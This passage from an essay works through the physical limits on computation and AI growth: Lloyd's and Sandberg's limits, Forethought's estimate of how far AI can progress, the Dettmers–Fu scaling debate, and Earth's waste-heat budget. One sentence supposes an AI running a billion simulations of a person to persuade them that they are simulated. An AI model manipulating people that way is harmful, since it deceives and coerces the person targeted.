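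The laptop's memory depends on how many states it can be in. Lloyd estimated that number by assuming that the whole kilogram has turned into light filling the litre at about 590 million kelvins. The result is 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, about 75 billion times less than the Bekenstein bound. Including other kinds of particles makes little difference, because even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise the memory only tenfold.

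Each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> times per second. A signal takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimetre laptop, long enough for each bit to flip more than eight billion times. The laptop would therefore be much better at many separate calculations than at one long chain in which every step depends on a result from the other side.

Compressing the laptop shortens the delay. Its maximum speed stays the same, because its energy does, but a smaller volume has fewer possible states and so less memory. At a radius of 1.5 × 10<sup>−27</sup> metres, it becomes a black hole and can't get any smaller:

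| | One litre | Black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> |
| Memory in bits | 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Times a bit can flip while a signal crosses | About 10<sup>10</sup> | About 1 |

The black hole's memory would be about 5,000 terabytes, and every bit could in effect communicate with every other at each step. But a black hole this small would evaporate in about 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds, after at most about 10<sup>32</sup> operations. Its user would have to encode the problem in the matter that formed it and read the answer from the radiation it gave off. This could work only if black holes preserve information, and nobody has a complete theory of how they would process it. Reilly and Lloyd (2025) calculate in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* that only half of a black hole's energy is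 available for computing.

### Why no known device could run this way

Even in its one-litre form, the laptop would be about 40 times as hot as the centre of the Sun. Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion and says that packaging problems alone make it unlikely that anyone could reach the limit.

No known process could release all the energy in an ordinary kilogram. Physicists have never seen protons and neutrons disappear except when they meet antimatter. Lloyd assumed they could also disappear without it, because the formation and evaporation of a black hole would destroy them. If they can't, most of the kilogram's energy doesn't count. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* makes explicit that the theorem includes only energy above the lowest state the system can reach. Fusing hydrogen into iron releases less than 1% of its mass as energy. Counting only that energy would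 lower the limit to about 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> operations per second.

The laptop would also need perfect control over its particles. It would look like a hot gas, but the particles would have to be in an exactly determined state at every moment. Quantum computers already achieve something like this with small numbers of particles, and their bits can flip as fast as the theorem allows for the energy that drives them. That energy comes from weak interactions with electric or magnetic fields, and the computation doesn't use the far larger energy in the particles' mass.

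Lloyd also considered a cooler machine that stores one bit on each of the roughly 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei in a kilogram of ordinary matter. If each bit flipped 10<sup>15</sup> times per second, the machine would perform 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second. Sandberg gives the same switching rate as the limit for computers made of molecules. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, switching this fast takes at least 1.7 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules, more than a quarter of the energy that bonds two carbon atoms in diamond. Much faster switching would begin to break the molecules apart.

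Reading just 1% of the memory, or 10<sup>23</sup> bits, through a single connection at a trillion bits per second would take about 3,000 years. A practical design would need a huge number of connections working in parallel.

### What errors and cooling take away

Even a reversible computer has to erase its errors, and the Landauer limit applies to each bit it erases. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that if a fraction ε of operations go wrong, a computer has to erase about ε log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits per operation. A longer computation therefore needs proportionally more energy for error correction, however rare the errors are.

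Lloyd's laptop could remove these bits only by radiating them from its surface. Lloyd found that it would overheat if more than about one operation in ten billion produced an error. Even at that error rate, it would radiate 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, roughly as much as the Sun, and would need new energy equivalent to its entire mass in less than a nanosecond. He concluded that the machine would have to run below its maximum speed.

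His ordinary-matter machine would have a milder form of the same problem. At room temperature and with one error in ten billion operations, error correction would release at least 100 billion watts from a single kilogram. To reduce this to a kilowatt, the machine would have to run 100 million times slower, at about 10<sup>32</sup> operations per second, or make only about one error in 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Nobody knows how to achieve such a low error rate in a machine this dense and fast, though no physical law rules it out.

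### The speed of light

A larger machine has room for more processors and memory, but its parts are further apart. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, a delay a person would barely notice. To a mind thinking a million times faster than a human, the same delay would feel like about 12 hours, and waiting for a reply to a question would feel like about a day.

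Sandberg measures the effect of delay by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a machine by the time a processor takes for one step. The result, S, is the number of steps each processor can complete while it waits for a signal. In the brain, signals travel at about 100 metres per second over about 10 centimetres, and a neuron takes about a millisecond per step, so S is about 1.

Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates how large a machine can be if S stays near 1 and signals travel at the speed of light. If each step takes a nanosecond, the radius can be at most about 15 centimetres. If each step takes a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, the limit is 0.15 micrometres. A machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could take only 25 steps per second.

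The parts of a mind can coordinate more slowly than this. The human mind acts as a whole over a few hundred milliseconds, so Sandberg estimates that a software version could span about 30,000 kilometres and still think at normal speed. At a million times that speed, it could span at most 30 metres, but a sphere that wide has the volume of about ten million human brains. If engineers could cool a system of that size, a single mind could be both much larger and much faster than a person's.

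### Sandberg's planet-sized minds

Enthusiasts call a computer on the scale of a planet a "Jupiter brain". Sandberg designed one called Zeus, a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. A solid diamond sphere couldn't be much larger, because at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres the pressure at its centre would begin to crush the bonds between its atoms. Material half as dense would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross.

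The processors in Zeus are 0.3 millimetres wide and take a picosecond, a thousandth of a nanosecond, for each step. A signal can cross one processor in one step. Each processor is linked to about 100 others. Only 1% of the links are long, but these take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. Sandberg therefore puts the processors in an outer layer 1,350 metres thick and fills the interior with connections. A message between distant processors takes about 40 billion steps, which would feel like more than a year if each step felt like a millisecond.

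He calculates that Zeus would contain 5 × 10<sup>37</sup> processors and perform up to 10<sup>49</sup> operations per second. But that many processors of this size would fill hundreds of thousands of planets as large as Zeus. His volumes leave room for about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> processors, which would perform 5 × 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second if each did one per step. The total could be much higher if each processor were a cluster of smaller ones, as he thinks likely.

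A second design, Uranos, is a cloud of solar collectors and computers orbiting the Sun at the Earth's distance. It would have far more power and surface area for cooling than Zeus, so it could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second. But a message would take 11 minutes on average, which a mind running a million times faster than a human would experience as about 21 years.

The third, Chronos, is a ball of quark matter, a hypothetical substance denser than an atomic nucleus. It has a radius of only 100 kilometres, but its parts switch so quickly that its S is the highest of the three:

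| System | Typical distance | Time per step | Steps per message (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 cm | 1 millisecond | About 1 |
| Zeus | 12,000 km | 1 picosecond | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Uranos | 200 million km | 1 picosecond | 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Chronos | About 100 km | 4 × 10<sup>−24</sup> seconds | More than 10<sup>20</sup> |

Chronos is also the least plausible. Anything with its mass should become a black hole once its radius falls below about 740,000 kilometres. Sandberg suggests that rapid rotation could prevent this, but he doesn't calculate whether it would be enough.

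A slower machine can do more work in total because it produces less heat per cubic metre and so can be larger. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* calculates that a sphere of low-power processors can have a radius of up to 470 metres without overheating. Running the processors at 3% of full speed would cut the heat per cubic metre a thousandfold and allow a radius of 470 kilometres. Each processor would do much less, but there would be a billion times as many, so the machine would do about 30 million times as much work. Slower processors can also stay synchronised over longer distances, so each synchronised group would be about 30 times as wide. But the machine would be 1,000 times as wide, so it would contain many more separate groups.

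A machine with long internal delays could still act as a single mind. In the human brain, fast local circuits handle much of perception and movement, and slower brain-wide processes step in when needed. Sandberg suggests that a larger mind could have many more such levels, with the highest running slowest. To such a civilisation as a whole, the outside world might seem to move at a convenient speed, though it would seem frozen to each member.

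Zeus's highest levels would be extremely slow compared with its own processors, but not compared with people. It could gather information from every part of itself at its centre and send back a decision in about 0.06 seconds, less time than a person needs to react to a sound.

### Roberts's black-hole argument

In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay apparently from 2023, the physicist Dan Roberts argues that an AI that kept improving itself would need more and more GPUs, the processors that run most current AI systems. About 10<sup>37</sup> of them gathered in one place would collapse into a black hole under their own gravity, so self-improvement can't continue forever. The essay appeared on the website of Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm where Roberts was an AI fellow.

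The number is about right, although the formula printed with it omits a factor of c². Roberts uses an Nvidia server that contains eight GPUs, weighs 130 kilograms and takes up 0.15 cubic metres. The mass of a pile of servers grows in proportion to their number, but its radius grows only with the cube root of that number, so a large enough pile must become a black hole. A pile of these servers would do so at about 150 million times the mass of the Sun and a radius of about 430 million kilometres.

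The pile would be crushed long before it became a black hole. By Sandberg's formula for pressure, servers of this density would be crushed at a radius of about 39,000 kilometres, even if they were as strong as diamond. A pile that size would contain about 10<sup>25</sup> GPUs, a trillionth of Roberts's figure. Servers in separate orbits, as in Uranos, would avoid being crushed. Because gravity limits only how much matter fits into a region, there could be more than 10<sup>37</sup> of them without forming a black hole if they were far enough apart, though messages between them would take longer.

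Better hardware could also do the same work with much less matter. If each GPU performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and each FLOP takes about 1,000 elementary operations, Roberts's 10<sup>37</sup> GPUs would perform 10<sup>55</sup> operations per second. About 20 tonnes of matter could do this at Lloyd's limit. Lloyd's ordinary-matter machine would need about 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, the mass of an asteroid roughly 10 kilometres wide. The figure of 10<sup>37</sup> therefore depends on the design of one particular server as well as on a fundamental limit, gravitational collapse.

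Some of the other obstacles Roberts describes are limits of current technology or money. He cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink only by another factor of four before heat causes errors, and points out that a cluster can't cost more than the world economy produces. The delay between distant GPUs is a fundamental limit, but how long it is depends on the layout. He assumes typical distances grow with the square root of a data centre's floor area. In a building that also grew upwards, they would grow only with the cube root of its volume.

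The argument also assumes that greater intelligence requires more hardware, not just better algorithms. Roberts offers no formula that relates the number of GPUs to what an AI can do. He asks whether anything would be possible with 10<sup>37</sup> GPUs but not with 10<sup>36</sup>. He doubts that physical limits will matter for scientific research, since people can already do it without GPUs. He thinks the limits probably matter only to someone who imagines AI as an infinitely powerful god.

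Roberts still claims that physics can "cut off the very long tail of AI risk", but he doesn't identify a specific danger that it rules out. He leaves open whether an AI could create artificial life, or run a billion simulations of a person to persuade the real one that they are probably simulated. If Riedel's estimate of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second is enough to simulate a brain, a billion simulations would need roughly 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP per second, or 10<sup>16</sup> GPUs. That is an enormous number to build, but 10<sup>21</sup> times fewer than would form a black hole. Recording the person's brain in enough detail might well be harder than finding the computing power.

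## How much room is left above today's computers

Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop would outperform any real computer by more than 30 orders of magnitude, but nobody knows how to build it. A more practical question is how far AI could improve using machines that engineers might be able to build and energy they might be able to collect. In February 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill tried to answer this question for Forethought in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They called it a rough research note and warned that they had limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

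The room for improvement can be measured in effective compute, which is raw computation multiplied by the gains from better software. If a company doubles its number of chips and also finds a training method that needs a fifth of the computation, its effective compute rises tenfold. A tenfold rise is one order of magnitude, or OOM.

### Forethought's estimate

Davidson and colleagues added up the room in software, in chip technology and in the number of chips:

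| Source of improvement | Room in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 13 OOMs |
| Better chips | About 6 OOMs |
| More chips, using energy collected on Earth | About 5 OOMs |
| More chips, using the Sun's whole output | About 9 further OOMs |

How much of this room an intelligence explosion could use depends on what AI systems can do for themselves. If they can improve only their own software, the limit is 13 OOMs. If they can also design better chips, it is 19. If AI and robots can build the chips as well, it is 24 OOMs with energy from the Earth, or 33 with all the Sun's energy.

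These figures describe the distance to an upper limit, which Davidson and colleagues don't predict anyone will reach. They set aside human constraints and note that regulation or diminishing returns could slow progress much earlier.

### Better chips

The estimate for chips starts from the Landauer limit and has four steps:

1. At room temperature, one joule can erase about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits.
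2. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it loses 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps.
3. Dividing 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> by 10 gives a limit of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule.
4. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per joule, so they could improve by a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 OOMs.

Davidson and colleagues present this as the limit for irreversible computers, but it assumes ten erasures per FLOP, which is too few because an ordinary 8-bit multiplier erases about 320 bits. With 320 erasures per FLOP, the limit falls to about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per joule. It falls further if each erasure takes 1 eV, which Cannell considers necessary for a reliable bit in a conventional computer.

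They also cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times more efficient. The possible limits are therefore far apart:

| Assumption | FLOP per joule | Room above 10<sup>13</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for conventional chips | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 2.3 OOMs |
| 320 erasures at 1 eV each | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 3.3 OOMs |
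| 320 erasures at the Landauer limit | 10<sup>18</sup> | 5 OOMs |
| 10 erasures at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 6.5 OOMs |
| Fully reversible computing | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

The starting figure of 10<sup>13</sup> looks too high for 8-bit arithmetic. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a power draw of about 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs (GB200). Each GPU can perform about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second, so the rack manages at most 2.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule. If each operation requires 320 erasures at the Landauer limit, that leaves 5.6 OOMs of room for improvement. This is almost one OOM less than the 6.5 that Davidson and colleagues calculated, though it still rounds to the 6 OOMs they used in their totals.

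Most of that room is beyond the reach of conventional chips, and progress is fairly slow. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, which found that their energy efficiency was rising by a factor of about 1.34 a year. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take 18 years, and an improvement of 5.6 orders of magnitude would take 44. AI systems that were good at designing chips might shorten both times, but the larger improvement would still require a new technology.

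### More chips and more energy

Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, based on data centres using 1–1.5% and AI accounting for 10–20% of that. They thought AI's share could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%. They also estimated that solar power collected on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Multiplying the two increases gives a factor of about 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which they rounded down to 5.

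AI has since taken up some of this room. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at the same rate and efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, its power demand grew about 1.9-fold a year. AI's share of electricity would then have roughly tripled by late 2026, to between 0.3% and 0.9%, which would reduce the remaining room by only about half an order of magnitude. This estimate extrapolates from trends, and a direct measurement could differ considerably.

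The world uses about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. A tenth of that, 350 gigawatts, could supply about 290 AI sites with 400,000 GPUs each, based on Infobae's estimate that one such site would need 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling.

The factor of 3,000 for solar power is optimistic. People use about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts of energy of all kinds, and 3,000 times as much would be about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity could not collect this much even if they covered every continent and ocean. If they covered a tenth of the planet's surface, equal to about a third of its land, they would supply roughly 100 times what people use now. That would lower the estimate for Earth-based energy by 1.5 orders of magnitude.

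Much more energy is available in space. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, and the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of it. Davidson and colleagues allowed for a further billionfold increase from capturing the Sun's output, which would take a vast swarm of collectors like Sandberg's Uranos.

Their total of 14 OOMs for Earth and space together is cautious. By their percentages, AI used roughly 7 gigawatts in early 2025, and the Sun's output is almost 17 OOMs greater. Their total is lower partly because of rounding and partly because they assume AI would get only 10–30% of the electricity. A smaller limit for solar power on Earth wouldn't change the total, because it would leave correspondingly more to gain in space.

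### Better software

Software contributes the most to the estimate and has the weakest evidence behind it. Davidson and colleagues began by comparing a person with GPT-6, which didn't yet exist. They assumed that a human brain performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP during a lifetime of learning and that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. If a FLOP in GPT-6 was about as useful as one in a brain, the model would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn the same amount. Software could then improve by at least five orders of magnitude before it matched the brain.

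They then argued that the brain is far from the best possible learner. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of what they take in is poor training material. Evolution also searches blindly, and it was limited to brains that could grow and survive in a body. So they added another 4 to 12 OOMs, a range taken from work that Davidson had not yet published. The total was 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13.

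The figure of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP came from extending a trend in which each generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training computation as the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to continue this trend, and another hundredfold increase gives 10<sup>29</sup> for GPT-6.

GPT-5 broke the pattern by using less training computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI had found a more efficient way to improve its models. Companies first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, which is called pre-training, and then refine it in post-training. In 2024, researchers developed post-training methods that teach models to reason. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the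 pre-training. OpenAI used them on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more computation than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI would eventually apply the new methods to larger models.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It described the training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, as reported in Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company didn't give a figure in FLOP, but the available facts allow a rough calculation:

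1. Each Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them can perform 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>.
2. Infobae puts the length of the run at 90 to 120 days, though without naming a source. At full speed, the GPUs would have performed 1.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> to 2.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in that time.
3. Large training runs use only part of this capacity. If OpenAI achieved between 20% and 40%, the total was between 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.
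4. If the company trained with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast, the total could have reached 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>.

The result is 50 to 250 times smaller than 10<sup>29</sup>. Other figures from the same period are similar or lower. Epoch AI listed the training run for Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

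With 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, the gap between the model and a brain shrinks from 5 OOMs to 3. The range for software becomes 7 to 15 OOMs, and the midpoint falls from 13 to 11. Each of the totals falls by the same amount:

| What AI systems can improve | February 2025 | With 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 OOMs | 11 OOMs |
| Software and chip design | 19 OOMs | 17 OOMs |
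| Software, chip design and production, with energy from Earth | 24 OOMs | 22 OOMs |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | 33 OOMs | 31 OOMs |

The smaller number isn't reassuring, because the best possible learner would be as good as before, so the ceiling is just as high. If GPT-6 Astra is about as capable as Davidson and colleagues expected GPT-6 to be, OpenAI reached that level with a hundredth of the computation, and AI is closer to the ceiling than they thought. If it is less capable, software is less efficient than the revised figure implies, and more than 11 orders of magnitude remain.

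The figure for human learning is also uncertain. A brain that performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 30 years. With Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> per second, the total would be 100 times lower and the room for software improvement 2 OOMs greater. With Kurzweil's 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, the room would be 1.3 OOMs smaller.

The 4 to 12 orders of magnitude beyond the brain are harder to test. Taken literally, the middle of this range means that a program could use only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP to learn as much as a person does in 30 years. One Blackwell GPU could do that in four seconds, or in less than a thousandth of a second at the top of the range. Gains this large seem more plausible if they appear only in very large training runs. A huge data centre might then become far more capable, while a single GPU would still learn slowly.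 Cunningham and colleagues reported that past improvements in algorithms had mostly helped large systems.

### Dettmers's objection

Tim Dettmers, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist known for his work on running AI models with low-precision numbers, thinks computers are much closer to their limits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he complains that people who discuss superintelligence treat computation as abstract. A real computer has to bring data together before it can process them, and moving data now takes more resources than arithmetic.

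Dettmers points to caches, the small, fast memories beside a processor. A chip has several levels of cache made with the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their contents are further away. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help much less with moving data. Dettmers says that memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. He says engineers could easily build a chip that performs 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough to make it useful.

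For each word or piece of a word that a language model writes, the chip reads the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and performs about two operations with each. Each second, a Blackwell GPU can read about 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes from its main memory and perform about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations. It could do 625 operations for every one-byte weight it reads, but serving a single user takes only two, so it uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity and spends the rest of the time waiting for data. If it serves 300 users together, it can use each weight for all of them, but it also has to read the earlier text of each conversation, which the users don't share.

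Dettmers argues that GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from one-time changes, such as special circuits for AI arithmetic, faster memory and the move from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and finally 4 bits. He expects improvements to whole racks of GPUs to run out in 2026 or 2027. In his view, equal steps of progress in any field need exponentially growing resources. Exponential improvement in chips used to provide those resources for AI, but now spending has to grow instead. In December 2025 he concluded that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

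Dettmers doubts that a superintelligence would change this, because it would face the same diminishing returns as human engineers and could not greatly speed up the manufacturing and testing of new memory chips. He also considers the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, close to physically optimal. But he isn't dismissive of AI in general, and wrote a month later that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

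Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, which sells computing for AI, answered in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that the constraints are real but thinks present systems are far from any ceiling. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of what their chips can do, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. He also argues that models lag behind hardware, because the models available in December 2025 were trained on older chips and companies had yet to make full use of clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs.

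Fu's argument about unused capacity can account for only about one order of magnitude. Full use would be a fivefold gain over 20% use and a twentyfold gain over 5%. This could keep AI improving for a few years without better chips, but it has little bearing on the remaining orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate. Low use also results partly from the problem Dettmers describes. SemiAnalysis's *Model FLOPs utilization* explains that memory usually limits how fast a model writes, so low use during writing doesn't necessarily mean that the software is bad.

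### Chips and models in 2026

Chips kept improving in 2026, mostly in ways that FLOP counts don't measure. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an index that Epoch AI built to compare how many requests different chips can handle at once. Each request comes with 262,000 tokens of stored text, so memory matters as well as arithmetic. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 is equivalent to eight of its older H200 chips, although its advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. The GB300 draws about twice as much power as an H200, so the gain per joule is closer to fourfold.

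An eightfold gain is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPUs no longer improve. But the index estimates what the hardware should be able to do, and when Epoch ran the language model Kimi K3 on the GB300, the chip delivered about half the predicted output. Epoch expects a gain of only about 2.2 times from the GB300 to its successor, Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200. This fits Dettmers's view that large jumps come from features that can be added only once.

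The evidence on cost is less favourable to Dettmers, who thinks performance per dollar stopped improving long before 2023. Heffernan cites an Epoch analysis from August 2026, which found that AI chips' performance per dollar had risen about 49% a year since 2023, more than tripling in three years.

SemiAnalysis's *InferenceX Articles* reports that each generation of GPUs can read two to three times as many bytes per second as the last, but that the delay before the first byte arrives hasn't improved. In one of its examples, the memory of a B200, another Blackwell chip, is fast enough in theory for the chip to generate 3,047 tokens per second for one user, but real systems come nowhere near that. Much of the shortfall comes from the time GPUs spend starting and coordinating many small programs, which better software can reduce.

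SemiAnalysis also recorded that the output of an AMD chip running DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose 110-fold in 26 days. The chip hadn't changed, so the gain supports Fu's claim that software leaves much of the hardware unused. But nobody can repeat that gain on the same chip. The software must have started at less than 1% of what the chip could deliver, as can happen in the first weeks after a new model appears.

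AI models also kept improving. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, four points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is above the pre-Astra trend. So progress did not plateau in 2026, although the two years that Dettmers allowed for scaling had not yet passed.

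We can't tell from these scores how much of the progress came from hardware. OpenAI trained Astra on more GPUs than any of its earlier models, as Fu had expected. But if most of Anthropic's models used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, better methods must explain much of their improvement. Even the software around a finished model can make a large difference. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* describes two tests of Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve. The same model scored 62.7% in the standard test and 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

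Scaling will probably last longer than Dettmers predicted, but not at its recent pace. Nvidia's chief executive said there were already plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts training runs of 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP by 2028, about 15 times its figure for 2026.

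The power supply will eventually slow this growth. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency improves 34% a year and training runs don't get longer, the power needed for the largest run must grow by a factor of 3.7 each year. Astra's 100,000 GPUs would need about 0.3 gigawatts by Infobae's method. With power growing at that rate from there, the largest run would need nearly 60 gigawatts in 2030 and more than 200 in 2031, the latter about 6% of the world's present electricity use. The recent pace could therefore continue past 2027, but it can't last much beyond 2030 unless chips improve faster.

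Dettmers's argument is strongest as a forecast about GPUs and transformers over the next few years, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a different technology could do. The overhead of moving data along wires is an engineering limit, and he offers no calculation to show that the transformer is close to optimal. The comparison with the brain suggests that it is far from optimal, since Astra probably needed about a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning.

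Even his rule about exponential resources leaves room for much progress. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute raises ability by only the same fixed amount. The jump from GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, to GPT-4 took about 4 OOMs more training compute. At 4 OOMs each, the 22 OOMs available with energy from Earth would allow five more jumps of that size. Software also improved between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so the jump in effective compute was larger and fewer repeats would fit, perhaps three or four.

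## Waste heat, factories and self-copying machines

Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, and so does most of the energy used to build it. Engineers can remove the heat from one data centre by warming the air or a river, but the planet as a whole can lose heat only by radiating it into space. This limits how much energy a civilisation of machines could use on the planet. The limit is high, so how soon machines could reach it depends on how fast they can build more machines.

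### Earth's heat balance

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight and radiates almost exactly as much back, mostly as infrared. Radiation is the only way for heat to leave the planet, as the physicist Tom Murphy explains on his blog Do the Math. A body radiates energy at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so if something adds heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat as well.

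A formula for the warming comes from Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. If q is the added heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight and T is the temperature before the heat was added, the temperature rises by

ΔT = T × [(1 + q)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1].

Added heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts, would raise Earth's absolute temperature by about 0.25%. Earth radiates to space like a body at 255 kelvins, so the warming would be about 0.6 °C. Using the average surface temperature of 288 kelvins, which is higher because of the greenhouse effect, gives 0.7 °C.

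Climate feedbacks would increase this warming, partly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The added heat is 2.4 watts per square metre, slightly less than the 2.7 watts that Balbi and Lingam cite for the greenhouse effect of human activity so far. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds just under 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C. If waste heat had the same effect per watt, the added 2.4 watts would eventually warm the surface by nearly 2 °C.

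| Added heat | Share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Surface warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts (today) | 0.02% | 1 | 0.01 °C |
| 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts | 1% | 60 | 0.7 °C |
| 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts | 5% | 300 | 3.5 °C |
| 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts | 10% | 600 | 7 °C |
| 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts | 21% | 1,300 | 14 °C |

The last two rows understate the danger because they leave out the runaway greenhouse effect, in which water vapour traps so much heat that the oceans eventually evaporate. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) reports that the threshold is 10% more sunlight in one climate model and more than 21% in another, probably because the models treat clouds differently. Waste heat would probably have much the same effect as an equal amount of extra sunlight.

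### New heat and redirected sunlight

Fusion and fission release energy that would otherwise have stayed in matter, so every watt they produce adds a watt of heat. Fossil fuels do the same and add carbon dioxide. Power beamed from solar collectors in space also adds its full amount as heat if the sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth.

A solar panel on the ground mostly uses light that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so it adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers. Suppose 1,000 watts of sunlight fall on a square metre of desert that reflects 30% of it. Covering the sand with a panel that reflects 10% raises the absorbed power from 700 watts to 900. If the panel turns a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, it supplies 250 watts and adds 200 watts of heat. That is 0.8 watts of added heat for each watt of electricity, which is not much better than fusion.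 A panel over the sea would add no heat, because the sea usually reflects less light than the panel would.

In estimating the room for AI progress, Forethought assumed that solar power could multiply the world's energy supply by 3,000. If fusion supplied that much energy instead, the added heat would equal half the sunlight Earth absorbs, far beyond either threshold for a runaway greenhouse.

### Could machines boil the oceans?

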